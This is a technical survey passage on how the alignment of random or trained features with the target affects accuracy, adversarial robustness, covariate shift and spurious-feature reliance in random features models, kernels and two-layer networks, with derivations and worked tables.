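If a direction with little variance helps to predict the label, a predictor can gain accuracy by being steep along it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples can arise this way. In one experiment, they altered CIFAR-10 photographs slightly so that a standard network assigned them to randomly chosen classes, then relabelled them with those classes. The labels looked wrong to a person, yet a new network trained on these images classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly. The small alterations must have contained patterns that also predict the class in ordinary images.

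Ilyas and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. The attacker's budget is in Euclidean distance, but the natural unit for the data along each direction is the standard deviation in that direction. This definition does not involve random weights.

Their theoretical example has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, with inputs drawn from N(yμ, Σ). The most accurate classifier predicts the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. Suppose there are two independent coordinates with class means ±1 and ±0.2 and standard deviations 1 and 0.1. The coefficients Σ⁻¹μ are then 1 and 20. The large coefficient on the second coordinate helps accuracy because that coordinate's class means are two standard deviations from zero, compared with one for the first. But an attacker can cancel the second coordinate's mean with a step of only 0.2.

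Ilyas and colleagues proved that adversarial training in this model keeps the means but replaces Σ with

½Σ + sI + √(sΣ + ¼Σ²),

where s is zero without an attack and larger for stronger attacks. (Their theorem covers a slight relaxation of the training problem and sufficiently small attacks.) The result blends the shape of the data with Euclidean distance. For a linear rule with coefficient vector b, the accuracy under attacks of length r is Φ((μ·b − r‖b‖)/√(bᵀΣb)), which gives the following percentages.

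| Rule | Coefficients | No attack | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 1 and 20 | 98.7 | 91.0 | 67.2 | 32.6 |
| Adversarially trained, s = 0.1 | 0.84 and 1.46 | 90.8 | 87.1 | 82.4 | 76.9 |
| First coordinate only | 1 and 0 | 84.1 | 81.6 | 78.8 | 75.8 |

The rule that fits the data best is also the most fragile. Ridge regression on the labels ±1 moves the coefficients in the same direction as adversarial training does, since it makes them proportional to (Σ + λI)⁻¹μ. With unlimited data and a penalty of 0.1 per sample, the coefficients are in the ratio 1 to 2 instead of 1 to 20.

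Another of their theorems states that, for a fixed total variance, vulnerability is lowest when all directions have equal variance. They measure vulnerability by the likelihood of the fitted Gaussians, which depends here on Σ but not on μ. A classifier's vulnerability also depends on μ, because a low-variance direction makes the classifier fragile only if that direction is informative. If the second coordinate had mean zero in both classes, for example, its coefficient would be zero and its small variance would do no harm.

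### Covariate shift

Inputs can also change without an attacker. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) gives the exact error of random features models when Gaussian inputs have different covariance matrices in training and at test time. The weights are isotropic, n, m and d grow in proportion, and the linear target has random coefficients that favour no direction.

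One way to rank shifts is to compare their variances along the principal directions of the training inputs. Let s_i be the training variance along direction i and t_i the test variance. Shift A is easier than shift B if the ratio of A's t_i to B's never decreases as s_i increases, and A's total test variance is no larger than B's. The easier shift therefore has a larger share of its variance in directions that already varied a lot in training. Many pairs of shifts can't be ranked, because each is worse in some directions.

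Ordinary linear regression shows why the order matters. With more samples than dimensions and label noise of variance τ², its test error is

τ²/(n − d − 1) · Σ_i t_i/s_i.

Training determines the coefficients poorly along directions with small s_i, so the error grows when the test inputs vary more along them. If half the directions have variance 1.6 in training and half have 0.4, swapping the two values at test time multiplies the error by 2.1.

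Tripuraneni and colleagues proved a similar result for random features. When the total variance stays the same, a harder shift never lowers the bias, and it never lowers the test error either if the label noise is weak enough. For ReLU features and inputs with average variance 1, noise is weak enough if its variance is at most 36% of the target's variance.

For m > n and no ridge penalty, their formula has a simple form:

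test error = error in the kernel limit + c · n/(m − n).

The kernel-limit error and c both depend on the shift, but not on m. The table gives the errors for ReLU features, n = 2d and noise variance 0.1. The target has variance 1 under all three test distributions, and the training variances are 1.6 and 0.4.

| Features per sample, m/n | Easier shift (variances 1.9 and 0.1) | No shift (1.6 and 0.4) | Harder shift (0.4 and 1.6) |
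|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Kernel limit | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

Tripuraneni and colleagues conclude that overparametrisation makes models more robust to covariate shift, because the gap in error between a harder and an easier shift never grows with m in this range. In the table, the gap between the harder shift and no shift falls from 0.20 to 0.11, but the ratio of the two errors rises from 1.5 to 2.1. Extra features reduce error under both distributions, but the error that remains in the kernel limit is proportionally more sensitive to the shift.

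The formula also implies that the shifted error is a linear function of the unshifted error across models of different widths, because width enters only through n/(m − n). The slope is at least 1 for a hard shift and at most 1 for an easy one, and it is 1.28 in the example with swapped variances. Image classifiers show a similar pattern. Recht and colleagues, cited by Tripuraneni and colleagues, found that each extra percentage point of accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to bring 1.7 points on a naturally shifted test set. The theorem may explain this pattern, although it concerns regression with a single family of models. The relation is also far from linear when m < n.

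Tuning the ridge penalty on unshifted data can be a mistake at moderate widths. Under hard shifts the best penalty may be much larger, and with the wrong penalty, adding features can raise the test error over some range of widths. In the kernel limit, however, the best penalty is the same for every shift that preserves the total variance.

Later work has extended these formulas. *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (2025) covers the error under covariate shift during training by gradient flow, the continuous-time version of gradient descent. *High-dimensional ridge regression with random features for non-identically distributed data* (Dabo and Bigot, 2026) allows the input variances to differ between samples as well as between training and test. This suits data that mix several classes, such as images of digits, where the pixel variances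 depend on the digit. All these papers keep the target fixed, but *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026) points out that the target may also change between training and test, and considers this at least as important to study.

### Training on fewer directions can help

A mismatch between training and test inputs can raise or lower the error. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) derived a formula for the kernel limit that covers any kernel, target and pair of input distributions. Like their earlier formula for matched distributions, it relies on the replica method and is not a proof. The kernel's eigenfunctions are uncorrelated over the training inputs but may overlap or change size over the test inputs, and a matrix of these overlaps determines how the shift affects the error. On 1,000 MNIST images of 8s and 9s, they found one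 reweighting of the test images that lowered the error and another that raised it. The error of trained networks with 2,000 units per layer changed as predicted in both cases.

Their linear example returns to inputs with unexplored directions. The training inputs vary in only q directions, with variance 1, while the test inputs vary equally in all d. Let A be the share of the target's squared coefficients that lies in the q explored directions. With noiseless labels, no ridge penalty and n ≤ q, their formula for the normalised test error reduces to

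(1 − n/q)·A + (1 − A).

When n is above q, only 1 − A remains. One target has about 99.5% of the sum of its squared coefficients in 40 of 120 directions and the rest in another 20. The formula gives these errors.

| Directions explored in training | 30 samples | 60 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 60 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 120 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

With 30 samples, the narrowest of the three training sets gives the lowest test error, even though the test inputs vary in every direction, because 30 samples determine 40 coefficients better than they determine 120. Training on the narrowest set also leaves a permanent error of 0.005, but this only matters once there is enough data to learn the other directions.

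This calculation assumes that the predictor is flat in the unexplored directions, which is true in the kernel limit. A finite random features model has random slopes there. In the earlier example with 784 pixels and 1,000 linear features, these slopes would add an error of 0.78 times the target's variance if the unexplored directions also had variance 1 at test time. An attacker exploiting the same slopes needs a step of only about 1.1 in the worst direction to change the output by one standard deviation of the target, while the random shift moves each input by about 27.

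### Spurious features

A correlation between parts of the input can also disappear at test time. Photographs of boats often have a blue background, so a model may use the background to recognise boats. The background is then a spurious feature, which correlates with the label but is not part of the target. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) measure how much a model relies on such a feature. They keep the spurious part of an input and replace the core part, such as the boat, with that of an unrelated input. Their measure is the covariance between the model's output on this new input and the original label, which is zero if the model ignores the background.

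Linear regression with more samples than dimensions and no ridge penalty has zero reliance on average, because it recovers the true coefficients apart from noise. A ridge penalty changes this. Suppose that each core coordinate has a spurious partner, that all coordinates have variance 1, and that the two in each pair have correlation c. For Gaussian inputs and a linear target of variance 1, Bombari and Mondelli's formula becomes

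reliance = c²ν/((1 + ν)² − c²),

where ν increases with the penalty. For c = 0.8, the reliance is 0 at ν = 0, peaks at 0.20 for ν = 0.6 and falls to 0.05 at ν = 10. A predictor that used only the spurious coordinates would score 0.64. A moderate penalty on squared coefficients favours splitting a coefficient between two correlated coordinates, while a very strong one shrinks the whole output.

Tuning for ordinary test error doesn't prevent this. Bombari and Mondelli proved that, with enough samples per dimension and uncorrelated core coordinates of equal variance, the penalty with the lowest test error lies in the range where reliance on the background is still rising. The background helps predict the label while the correlation lasts. When the correlation disappears, the resulting shift is a hard one in Tripuraneni and colleagues' order. In training, the direction in which both members of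 a pair move together has variance 1 + c, and the direction in which they move oppositely has variance 1 − c. At test time both have variance 1, so a larger share of the variance lies in the direction that varied less in training.

Random features add a penalty of their own. Bombari and Mondelli proved that, for m much larger than n, n proportional to d and an odd nonlinear activation such as tanh, the model's prediction at a new input approaches that of linear ridge regression with a penalty per sample of

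κ · d/n.

Here κ is the same ratio as in the estimate of how steeply tanh features fit noise, and it is larger for more nonlinear activations. More data lower the penalty, but width affects only its λ/m term, so a very wide model without a ridge penalty still relies on spurious features. In the example with c = 0.8 and n = 2.5d, the reliance is about 0.07 for tanh and 0.18 for a very steep, nearly step-shaped activation. In Bombari and Mondelli's simulations without a ridge penalty, tanh features showed clear reliance, while a nearly linear activation showed almost none.

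A model can even pick up parts of the input that have no correlation with the label. Bombari and Mondelli (2023), in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, consider backgrounds that are independent of the label. An interpolating model may still associate the background of one training image with that image's label. Suppose we show it the background of the training input x₁ with a new core part. Including x₁ in the training set changes the output by

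γ · (y₁ − f₋₁(x₁)),

where f₋₁ is the model trained without that sample. The bracket is the error the model would have made on x₁ if it had never seen it, so memorisation weakens as the model generalizes better. The factor γ measures how similar the two inputs look to the model's features, after removing whatever the other training samples already account for.

For m much larger than n and much smaller than d², Bombari and Mondelli proved that γ is nearly the same for all samples, is at most 1, and is at least about

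Σ_(k≥2) V_k a^k / Σ_(k≥1) V_k.

Here a is the fraction of input coordinates in the background, and V_k is the activation's variance at Hermite degree k. If the background makes up half the input, an activation with equal variance at degrees 1 and 2 has γ of at least 0.125, while for degrees 1 and 4 the bound is 0.03. In simulations with d = 1,000 and 100,000 features, the activation with degrees 1 and 4 did memorise less, although both had about the same test accuracy. Adding training samples raised test accuracy and made it harder to recover the training labels from the backgrounds alone. The same happened with random ReLU features on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images surrounded by a border of random noise.

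## Can the weights be fitted to the target, and does that make the model more robust?

So far, the first-layer weights have come from a distribution chosen without looking at the labels. Other methods use the labels to choose these weights and still find the output weights with a simple linear fit. These methods can make a model far more accurate, but whether they also make it more robust depends on the attack, the target, and whether the output weights come from ordinary or adversarial training.

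### Moving the frequencies towards the target

With cosine features, the approximation error bound is lowest when the density of the frequencies is proportional to |a(w)|, the amount of each frequency in the target. Leverage-score sampling can't find this density because it ignores the labels, but the fitted output weights contain information about it. If the frequencies have density p and the fit is good, then z_j ≈ a(w_j)/(m·p(w_j)), so a large output weight indicates a region with too few frequencies.

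Kammonen, Kiessling and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive random Fourier features with Metropolis sampling*, turned this into an algorithm:

1. Set all frequencies to zero and fit the output weights by ridge regression.
2. Add an independent Gaussian step to every frequency, and fit output weights z′ for the whole set of proposed frequencies at once.
3. Replace each w_j by its proposal w_j′ with probability min(1, (|z_j′|/|z_j|)^γ).
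4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then fit the output weights a final time.

If the approximation for z_j were exact, the frequencies would settle at a density proportional to |a|^(γ/(γ+1)), which approaches the ideal density as γ grows. For the Gaussian bump in 100 dimensions, the root mean square of |a|/p would be about 1,300 for γ = 1 and 1.2 for γ = 10, whatever the scale s of the bump. With frequencies from a fixed standard Gaussian, it was almost a billion at s = 0.5 and infinite at s = 1.5. But a larger γ requires more steps, so Kammonen and colleagues recommend γ = 3d − 2 as a compromise. They did not prove that the algorithm reaches the ideal density. Their convergence theorem covers a smoothed average of the output weights, while the algorithm uses the individual ones. A later paper, *Adaptive Random Fourier Features Training Stabilized By Resampling* (2024), adds a resampling step to the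 algorithm. When a few output weights dominate, this step draws a new set of frequencies from the current ones, with probability proportional to their output weights.

In *Comparing Spectral Bias and Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Kammonen, Liang and colleagues (2024) compared this method with stochastic gradient descent on networks of the same shape. They first measured spectral bias, the tendency to learn low frequencies before high ones. Their measure divides the target's variance into a low-frequency half and a high-frequency half. It equals 1 if all the remaining error is in the high-frequency half and 0 if both halves have the same error. On a one-dimensional target with a steep jump at zero, gradient descent stayed close to 1, while the adaptive method reached about 0. An accurate predictor for this target has to be fragile near the jump, where the target's slope is 100.

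To test robustness, they trained classifiers on MNIST digits to the same clean accuracy with both methods, using 1,024 cosine features per digit. Their "attack" added random Gaussian noise to the pixels. With noise on 50 random pixels, the adaptive classifier lost accuracy more slowly than the gradient-descent one. With noise on all 784 pixels, it lost accuracy faster, unless they chose the stopping time using validation images with the same noise. To first order, noise on 50 random pixels has the same effect as noise a quarter as strong on all 784, so the adaptive classifier may lose less accuracy under weak noise and more under strong noise.

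We can learn little about adversarial examples from the experiment, because a worst-case change to a 784-pixel image changes the output about 28 times as much as a random change of the same length.

### One gradient step on the first layer

Gradient descent can also adjust the first layer. In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (2022), Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues worked out the effect of a single step for standard Gaussian inputs when n, m and d grow in proportion. The weight vectors w_j start as draws from N(0, I/d), and the output weights start small and random.

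For squared error, the step adds to w_j a multiple of

z_j · (1/n) Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i)) σ′(w_j·x_i) x_i.

At the start f(x_i) is close to zero, and σ′(w_j·x_i) varies around its mean, κ₁ = E[σ′(t)] for a standard Gaussian t. Replacing both by these typical values gives

w_j → w_j + ηκ₁a_j v, with v = (1/n) Σ_i y_i x_i.

Here η is the step size, and a_j, which has variance 1/m, is √m times the initial output weight. All the weight vectors move along the same direction v, by different amounts. If W is the matrix with columns w_j, the step adds the rank-one matrix ηκ₁vaᵀ to it. Ba and colleagues proved that the error in this approximation is small, of order (log n)²/√n relative to the whole step.

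The direction v estimates the linear part of the target. If the target is a single ReLU neuron max(0, β·x) with its mean subtracted and no label noise, the squared cosine between v and β is about 0.42 for n = d and 0.88 for n = 10d.

The step size determines whether this helps with the nonlinear part. If η stays fixed as the network grows, each weight vector moves by only about 1/√m of its length. Ridge regression on the new features then has a lower test error than before, but it still cannot beat the best linear predictor. If η grows like √m, the weight vectors move by an amount comparable to their length. With η = c√m, their covariance matrix becomes

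Γ = I/d + c²κ₁²vvᵀ.

For the ReLU neuron, the quadratic part of the target has the matrix B = ββᵀ, up to a factor. In 1,000 dimensions, isotropic weights have α² = 0.001 with this part. If the step adds 0.1 to the variance along β, a tenth of the initial total variance, α² rises to 0.91. Ba and colleagues proved that for some targets, a large step reduces the error below that of the best linear predictor, with n still proportional to d.

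This step fails if the target has no linear part, because v then contains only noise. *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu, 2025) describes a method by Damian and colleagues for such cases. The method subtracts the linear part from the labels and takes one gradient step, with weight decay set to cancel the initial weights so that only the gradient remains. Each new weight vector then points roughly along Hw_j, where w_j is its initial value and H is the average of the target's matrix of second derivatives. The method needs on the order of d² samples.

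For the quadratic target xᵀBx − tr B, H is 2B. With the activation t² − 1 and unlimited data, a single step gives isotropic weights a covariance proportional to B². In the half-and-half example, B² equals B, so the step raises α² from 0.5 to 1. The wide model's error falls from half the target's variance to zero, and its gradient energy doubles. When B has exponentially distributed eigenvalues, as in Ghorbani and colleagues' simulations, α² rises only from 0.5 to 0.75, because squaring B overemphasizes the largest eigenvalues.

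### Recursive feature machines

Kernel methods have no first layer to train, but one can rescale their inputs. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues introduced recursive feature machines for this purpose in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022). The method uses a kernel k_M(x, x′) = k(√M x, √M x′), where the matrix M sets how much each input direction counts. It starts with M = I and repeats two steps:

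1. Fit a predictor f by kernel regression with k_M.
2. Replace M by G^s, where G = (1/n) Σ_i ∇f(x_i)∇f(x_i)ᵀ.

The matrix G is the average outer product of the gradients. Its entry G_jj is the mean squared slope along coordinate j, and its trace is the gradient energy on the training inputs. The method therefore gives more weight to directions where the current predictor is steep. According to *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026), s is commonly 1/2. For the Gaussian kernel, using M is equivalent to drawing random frequencies from N(0, M), so each update changes the weight distribution of the corresponding random features model.

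Suppose the target is f⋆(x) = x₁² with 100 standard Gaussian inputs, and we fit the quadratic kernel (xᵀMx′)² to 1,000 noiseless samples without a ridge penalty. A quadratic function of 100 variables has 5,050 coefficients, so the data determine only about a fifth of them. The first predictor is xᵀAx. The top left entry of A is about 0.2, compared with 1 for the target, and the other entries are small and random. The predictor's normalised test error is about 0.8.

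The gradient of this predictor is 2Ax, so G is approximately 4A². The diagonal entries of G are about 0.18 for x₁ and 0.007 for each other coordinate. The update makes x₁ count about 25 times as much as any other coordinate with s = 1, and about 6 times as much with s = 1/2. The irrelevant coordinates still account for nearly four fifths of the gradient energy, since there are 99 of them. But the kernel multiplies two coordinates, so with s = 1 the eigenvalue for x₁² is about 600 times that for a product of two irrelevant coordinates. By Canatar and colleagues' formula, a second fit on fresh samples has an error of a few per cent. The predictor's gradient energy rises from a fifth of the target's to nearly the same as the target's, and almost all of it lies along x₁.

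The power s matters when several directions are relevant to different degrees. If the predictor already matches the quadratic target xᵀBx − tr B, then G = 4B². Setting s = 1/2 makes M proportional to B, which is perfect alignment. Setting s = 1 overemphasizes large eigenvalues, as the single gradient step does. The first predictor also has to capture some of the target. On the plateau, isotropic weights produce a predictor proportional to ‖x‖² − d, which has the same mean squared slope in every direction, so the update only rescales M. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) recommends the method for targets that depend on several directions, or nonlinearly on one, where a linear model is not enough.

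### Better accuracy, slightly less robustness

Yadav and colleagues attacked recursive feature machines in the same way as their other image classifiers. They trained the machines with squared error and s = 1, and chose the number of updates, up to five, by clean validation accuracy. The updates often improved clean accuracy, but in those cases the base kernel, with M = I, was often more robust to attack. On KMNIST and QMNIST, the base kernel was clearly more robust at all attack sizes, under both per-pixel and Euclidean attacks. On Fashion-MNIST the two were about equally robust. For the Laplacian kernel, robustness fell as the number of updates grew. Because the differences were small, Yadav and colleagues called the two kinds of model nearly equally robust. On two-class tasks, recursive feature machines were almost always more robust than fully connected networks.

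The main exception was SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. There the Gaussian recursive feature machine was the most robust model tested, and its clean accuracy was 20 percentage points above the base kernel's. On KMNIST and QMNIST the Laplacian base kernel already classified 92.6% and 98.2% of clean images correctly, so the updates could add far fewer correct predictions.

One possible reason further updates would make a model more fragile is that they weaken the ridge penalty's restraint on steep directions. In Ilyas and colleagues' two-class example, the second coordinate is informative but easy to attack, and a ridge penalty of 0.1 per sample keeps its coefficient down to twice that of the first.

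We apply the update with s = 1 to the linear predictor, keeping only the diagonal of G and rescaling M so that the total weight stays the same. We drop the rest of G because the full matrix would have rank one and fix the ratio of the coefficients after the first fit. The steeper coordinate gets more weight, so the penalty shrinks its coefficient less in the next fit, and the coefficient grows again. The table gives the accuracies, in per cent, with unlimited data.

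| Updates | Ratio of coefficients | No attack | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 91.5 | 87.6 | 82.5 | 76.3 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 96.4 | 90.9 | 80.9 | 65.8 |
| 4 | 13 | 98.6 | 91.9 | 72.7 | 42.4 |

The updates raise accuracy when there is no attack and under the weakest attack, but lower it under the stronger ones. Yadav and colleagues did not test whether this mechanism explains their results, but it could be tested by comparing how much M favours low-variance directions after each update.

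### When the relevant directions are also the most robust

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about fitted weights. They consider labels y that depend on the input x only through k hidden directions. Let U be the k×d matrix whose orthonormal rows are these directions, so that Ux is the relevant part of the input. Their theorem assumes that the pair (y, Ux) is independent of the rest of the input, and that the attacker can move x by a Euclidean distance of at most r.

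For any predictor f, let h(z) be the average of f(x) over all inputs with Ux = z. The theorem states that

adversarial risk of h(Ux) ≤ adversarial risk of f(x).

So if any predictor achieves the lowest possible risk, one that uses only the hidden directions does too. An accurate model needs these same directions when there is no attack.

The proof first restricts the attacker of f to moves within the hidden directions, which cannot raise the risk of f. For any such move, averaging f's predictions over the irrelevant coordinates cannot increase the mean squared error, because squared error is convex and those coordinates are independent of the label. Moves in the irrelevant directions don't change the averaged predictor's output, so allowing them again doesn't raise its risk.

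The half-and-half example satisfies the assumptions. With isotropic weights, the wide model predicts ½(‖x‖² − d) and has a normalised adversarial risk of 0.5 + 1.13r + r². Averaging this prediction over the irrelevant half of the coordinates leaves half of the target function. This halves the risk at every attack size, to 0.25 + 0.56r + 0.5r².

Both conditions are necessary. Suppose the target is x₁, which has a correlation of 0.8 with an irrelevant coordinate x₂, and both coordinates have variance 1. Under attacks of length 0.9, the best linear predictor is about 0.53x₁ + 0.25x₂, with a risk of 0.63, while the best multiple of x₁ alone has a risk of 0.79. Splitting the coefficient between two correlated coordinates makes the predictor less steep for the same amount of signal.

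Per-coordinate attacks violate the second condition. For a linear target with independent inputs and a weak attack of this kind, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues found that the best predictor reduces the size of every coefficient by the same amount. This changes the predictor's direction unless all the coefficients have equal size.

### Training in two stages

The theorem guarantees that a robust predictor exists on the hidden directions, but an ordinary fit need not find it. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues therefore train a two-layer network in two stages:

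1. Train the first layer without attacks until enough of its weight vectors point along the hidden directions.
2. Freeze the first layer, draw a random bias for each unit, and fit the output weights by adversarial training on new samples.

The second stage is adversarial training of a random features model whose weights cover only the relevant directions. They proved that the number of samples and units this stage needs does not depend on d. The first stage uses most of the data. It needs on the order of d samples, up to logarithms, for a polynomial of one hidden direction with Gaussian inputs, and on the order of d² for the polynomials of several directions that they analyse. So in this setting, learning a robust predictor takes hardly more data than learning an accurate one. Finding the worst perturbation also becomes a smaller problem, because one can first project the inputs onto the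 k hidden directions.

If a hidden direction is easy to attack, adversarial training in the second stage of the procedure can give it less weight. A recursive feature machine trained with squared error has no step that does this.

In simulations with d = 100, 100 ReLU units and attacks of length 1, they compared this procedure with adversarial training of the whole network from a random start. The targets were a ReLU, a tanh and a quadratic function of one hidden direction. For all three, starting from the true direction gave a considerably lower adversarial risk. A direction learned by ordinary training also helped, although it was less accurate. The benefit appeared whether they froze the first layer or kept training it adversarially. Every iteration used new samples, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain why full adversarial training did worse. They suggest that adversarial training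 may be a poor way to learn the first layer.

### Can both results be right?

The theorem concerns the best predictor available on the relevant directions, while Yadav and colleagues measured the predictor that ordinary fitting produces after reweighting. They used a fixed Gaussian kernel for adversarial training, so they never combined fitted directions with an output layer trained against attacks.

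Their images also violate the theorem's assumptions because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. A robust predictor may therefore benefit from pixels that the label does not depend on, and reweighting can remove those pixels. Most of their attacks were per-pixel, which the theorem excludes. But the base kernel also did better under Euclidean attacks on KMNIST and QMNIST, so the choice of norm cannot fully explain its advantage.

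Even without adversarial training, fitting the weights can improve robustness when the original fit is poor. In the half-and-half example, the aligned model was steeper than the misaligned one but had lower risk except under very strong attacks. The gain on SVHN may have a similar cause, since the base kernel made many errors on that dataset even before any attack. When the base kernel is already accurate, reweighting has few errors left to remove, so any extra slope along easily attacked directions matters more.

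## How far do these results carry over to trained neural networks?

A random features model keeps its first layer fixed, whereas in most neural networks every layer is trained. Theorists can calculate the effect of training the first layer in only a few simple cases. For a quadratic target, it makes a network more accurate and steeper, just as better-aligned random weights do. For noisy labels, the choice of activation seems to matter more than which layer is trained. For deep networks trained on images, the evidence is experimental and concerns a different kind of misalignment.

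### Training the first layer on a quadratic target

Dohmatob and Bietti also analysed a fully trained network on their quadratic target f⋆(x) = xᵀBx − tr B, again with standard Gaussian inputs, unlimited noiseless data and a B without negative eigenvalues. The network is

f(x) = Σ_j (w_j·x)² + s.

All output weights stay at 1. Stochastic gradient descent trains the weight vectors w_j and the offset s, using a new sample at every step.

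The predictor's matrix is Σ_j w_jw_jᵀ, which can be any matrix with rank at most m and no negative eigenvalues. Ghorbani and colleagues proved that training finds the closest such matrix to B if it takes enough steps and the steps are small enough. This matrix keeps the m largest eigenvalues of B and their eigenvectors, and drops the rest. Training doesn't get stuck because the error curves downwards in some direction at every point where the gradient vanishes, other than a global minimum.

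If λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the eigenvalues of B, the network explains a share

(λ₁² + … + λ_m²)/(λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

of the target's variance. The normalised test error is 1 minus this share, and Dohmatob and Bietti showed that the normalised gradient energy equals the share itself. The two add up to 1, for the same reason as in the random features model with the activation t² − 1. The predictor is purely quadratic, and its error is uncorrelated with it.

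So the trade-off between accuracy and smoothness does not depend on freezing the features. But to reach zero error, the fully trained network needs only as many units as B has nonzero eigenvalues, while the error of a misaligned random features model stays on its plateau until m is of order d².

### The neural tangent model

Between these two extremes lies the neural tangent model, which replaces a network with its linear approximation around the starting weights. For the activation t², a small change a_j in the weight vector w_j changes (w_j·x)² by about 2(w_j·x)(a_j·x). The model is therefore

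f(x) = 2 Σ_j (w_j·x)(a_j·x) − c,

where the w_j keep their random starting values and training fits the changes a_j and the offset c. It has about md fitted parameters instead of m.

This model can correct any part of B that involves at least one direction in the span of the w_j. When m is below d, a share 1 − ρ of the directions lies outside this span, and the model misses only the block of B that couples those directions to one another. For isotropic starting weights, Ghorbani and colleagues derived a normalised test error of

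(1 − ρ)²(1 − α²) + (1 − ρ)α² for ρ below 1,

and zero for ρ of 1 or more. Here α is the alignment between the target and isotropic weights, so α² = tr(B)²/(d‖B‖²). The normalised gradient energy is again 1 minus the test error.

If B is proportional to the identity, then α is 1, the test error is 1 − ρ, and the gradient energy is ρ. Dohmatob and Bietti simulated this case with d = 450, between 10 and 1,500 units, and a million samples, and their measurements closely matched the theory.

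For other targets, the printed formula for the gradient energy, (ρ + ρ²)/2 + (ρ − ρ²)α²/2, is too low when ρ is below 1. At ρ = 0.5 and α² = 0.5 it gives 0.44, but the test error of 0.375 implies 0.625. The proof uses (PB + BP)/2 as the predictor's matrix, where P is the projection onto the span of the w_j, but the least-squares fit is PB + BP − PBP. The two matrices are equal only in special cases, such as when B is proportional to the identity.

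The next table gives the test errors of all three models when B has exponentially distributed eigenvalues. Ghorbani and colleagues used this target, which has α² close to 0.5, in their simulations. The random features are isotropic and use the activation t² − 1.

| Units per input dimension, ρ | Random features | Neural tangent | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
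| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The table compares models with the same number of units, which favours the neural tangent model over random features. With d = 450 and 450 units, the tangent model fits 202,500 coefficients. A quadratic function of 450 variables has only 101,475, so a random features model with 202,500 features could also represent the target. The fully trained network has a more basic advantage at small widths, because it finds the target's most important directions while the tangent model must use random ones.

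Quadratic targets are also the best case for the tangent model. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that when m is proportional to d, the model can't learn the parts of a target above degree 2, however large ρ is.

When B spreads over many directions, the three models differ under attack only through their test errors. Let E be the normalised test error. The same calculation as for the misaligned random features model gives each of them a normalised adversarial risk of

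E + 2(1 − E)r² + 2.26·r·√(E(1 − E)).

At ρ = 0.5 and r = 0.5, the risk is 1.34 for random features, 1.23 for the neural tangent model and 0.72 for the fully trained network. A perfect predictor would have a risk of 0.5, and one that always outputs zero would have a risk of 1. The fully trained network has the lowest risk of the three models, even though it is the steepest.

### Targets with few relevant directions

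Training the first layer helps most when the target depends on few directions, and there the small-attack approximation fails sooner. Suppose the target is x₁² − 1, which a fully trained network can reproduce with a single unit. An attack of length r can change the output by up to 2r|x₁| + r². The mean square of this is

4r² + 3.19r³ + r⁴,

while the gradient energy accounts only for the first term. At r = 0.1 the true value is 8% higher than the first term, and at r = 1 it is about twice as high. For a target that spreads over hundreds of directions, the gradient is much longer relative to the curvature, and the approximation stays accurate for larger attacks.

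Having few relevant directions also makes an attack easier to reuse across inputs. Dohmatob and Bietti consider an attacker who must apply the same shift, of length r, to every input. For small r, the best such shift changes the output by a mean square of r² times the largest eigenvalue of the matrix E[∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ]. The trace of this matrix is the gradient energy, which determines the effect of attacks tailored to each input.

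For the misaligned predictor ½(‖x‖² − d), all d eigenvalues are equal, so a single shift produces only 1/d of the mean squared change that shifts tailored to each input do. For x₁² − 1, one eigenvalue accounts for all the gradient energy, so to first order a single shift along x₁ produces as much change as tailored shifts, but it also changes the true answer.

### What remains of a random start

Before training, a network already computes some random function. The neural tangent results above leave this function out. To include it, Dohmatob and Bietti added the starting function

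f₀(x) = Σ_j z_j(w_j·x)²,

whose output weights z_j are random with variance 1/m, and fitted the tangent model on top of it. Their theorem states that keeping f₀ leaves the test error unchanged but increases the gradient energy by that of f₀. After normalisation, the increase is about 1/‖B‖². Their simulations covered two targets with d = 450. By this formula, the increase is about 1 for B = I/√d and about 450 for B = I/d.

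This theorem describes only the fitted correction, not the complete predictor, because the proof leaves out f₀ when it computes the final gradient. When ρ is at least 1, the test error is zero, so the complete predictor equals the target and must have the target's gradient energy. The correction is steep because it must cancel f₀ as well as fit the target. With unlimited data and complete training, the cancellation is exact at any width, and the complete predictor is the same as it would be without f₀. Dohmatob and Bietti reported that their simulations matched the theorem, so the gradient energies they plotted presumably also describe the correction alone.

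A random start does matter if training stops early. If a tenth of the initial difference between f₀ and the target remains, and B = I/d, the leftover part of f₀ adds about 4.5 to both the normalised gradient energy and the normalised test error. It therefore reduces both robustness and accuracy, as in the random features model with random initial output weights.

Limited data can also preserve the gradient energy of f₀, because gradient descent doesn't change what the samples leave undetermined. In a wide network with d = 450, 10,000 samples determine about a tenth of the 101,475 coefficients of a quadratic function, so about nine tenths of that energy would remain after training.

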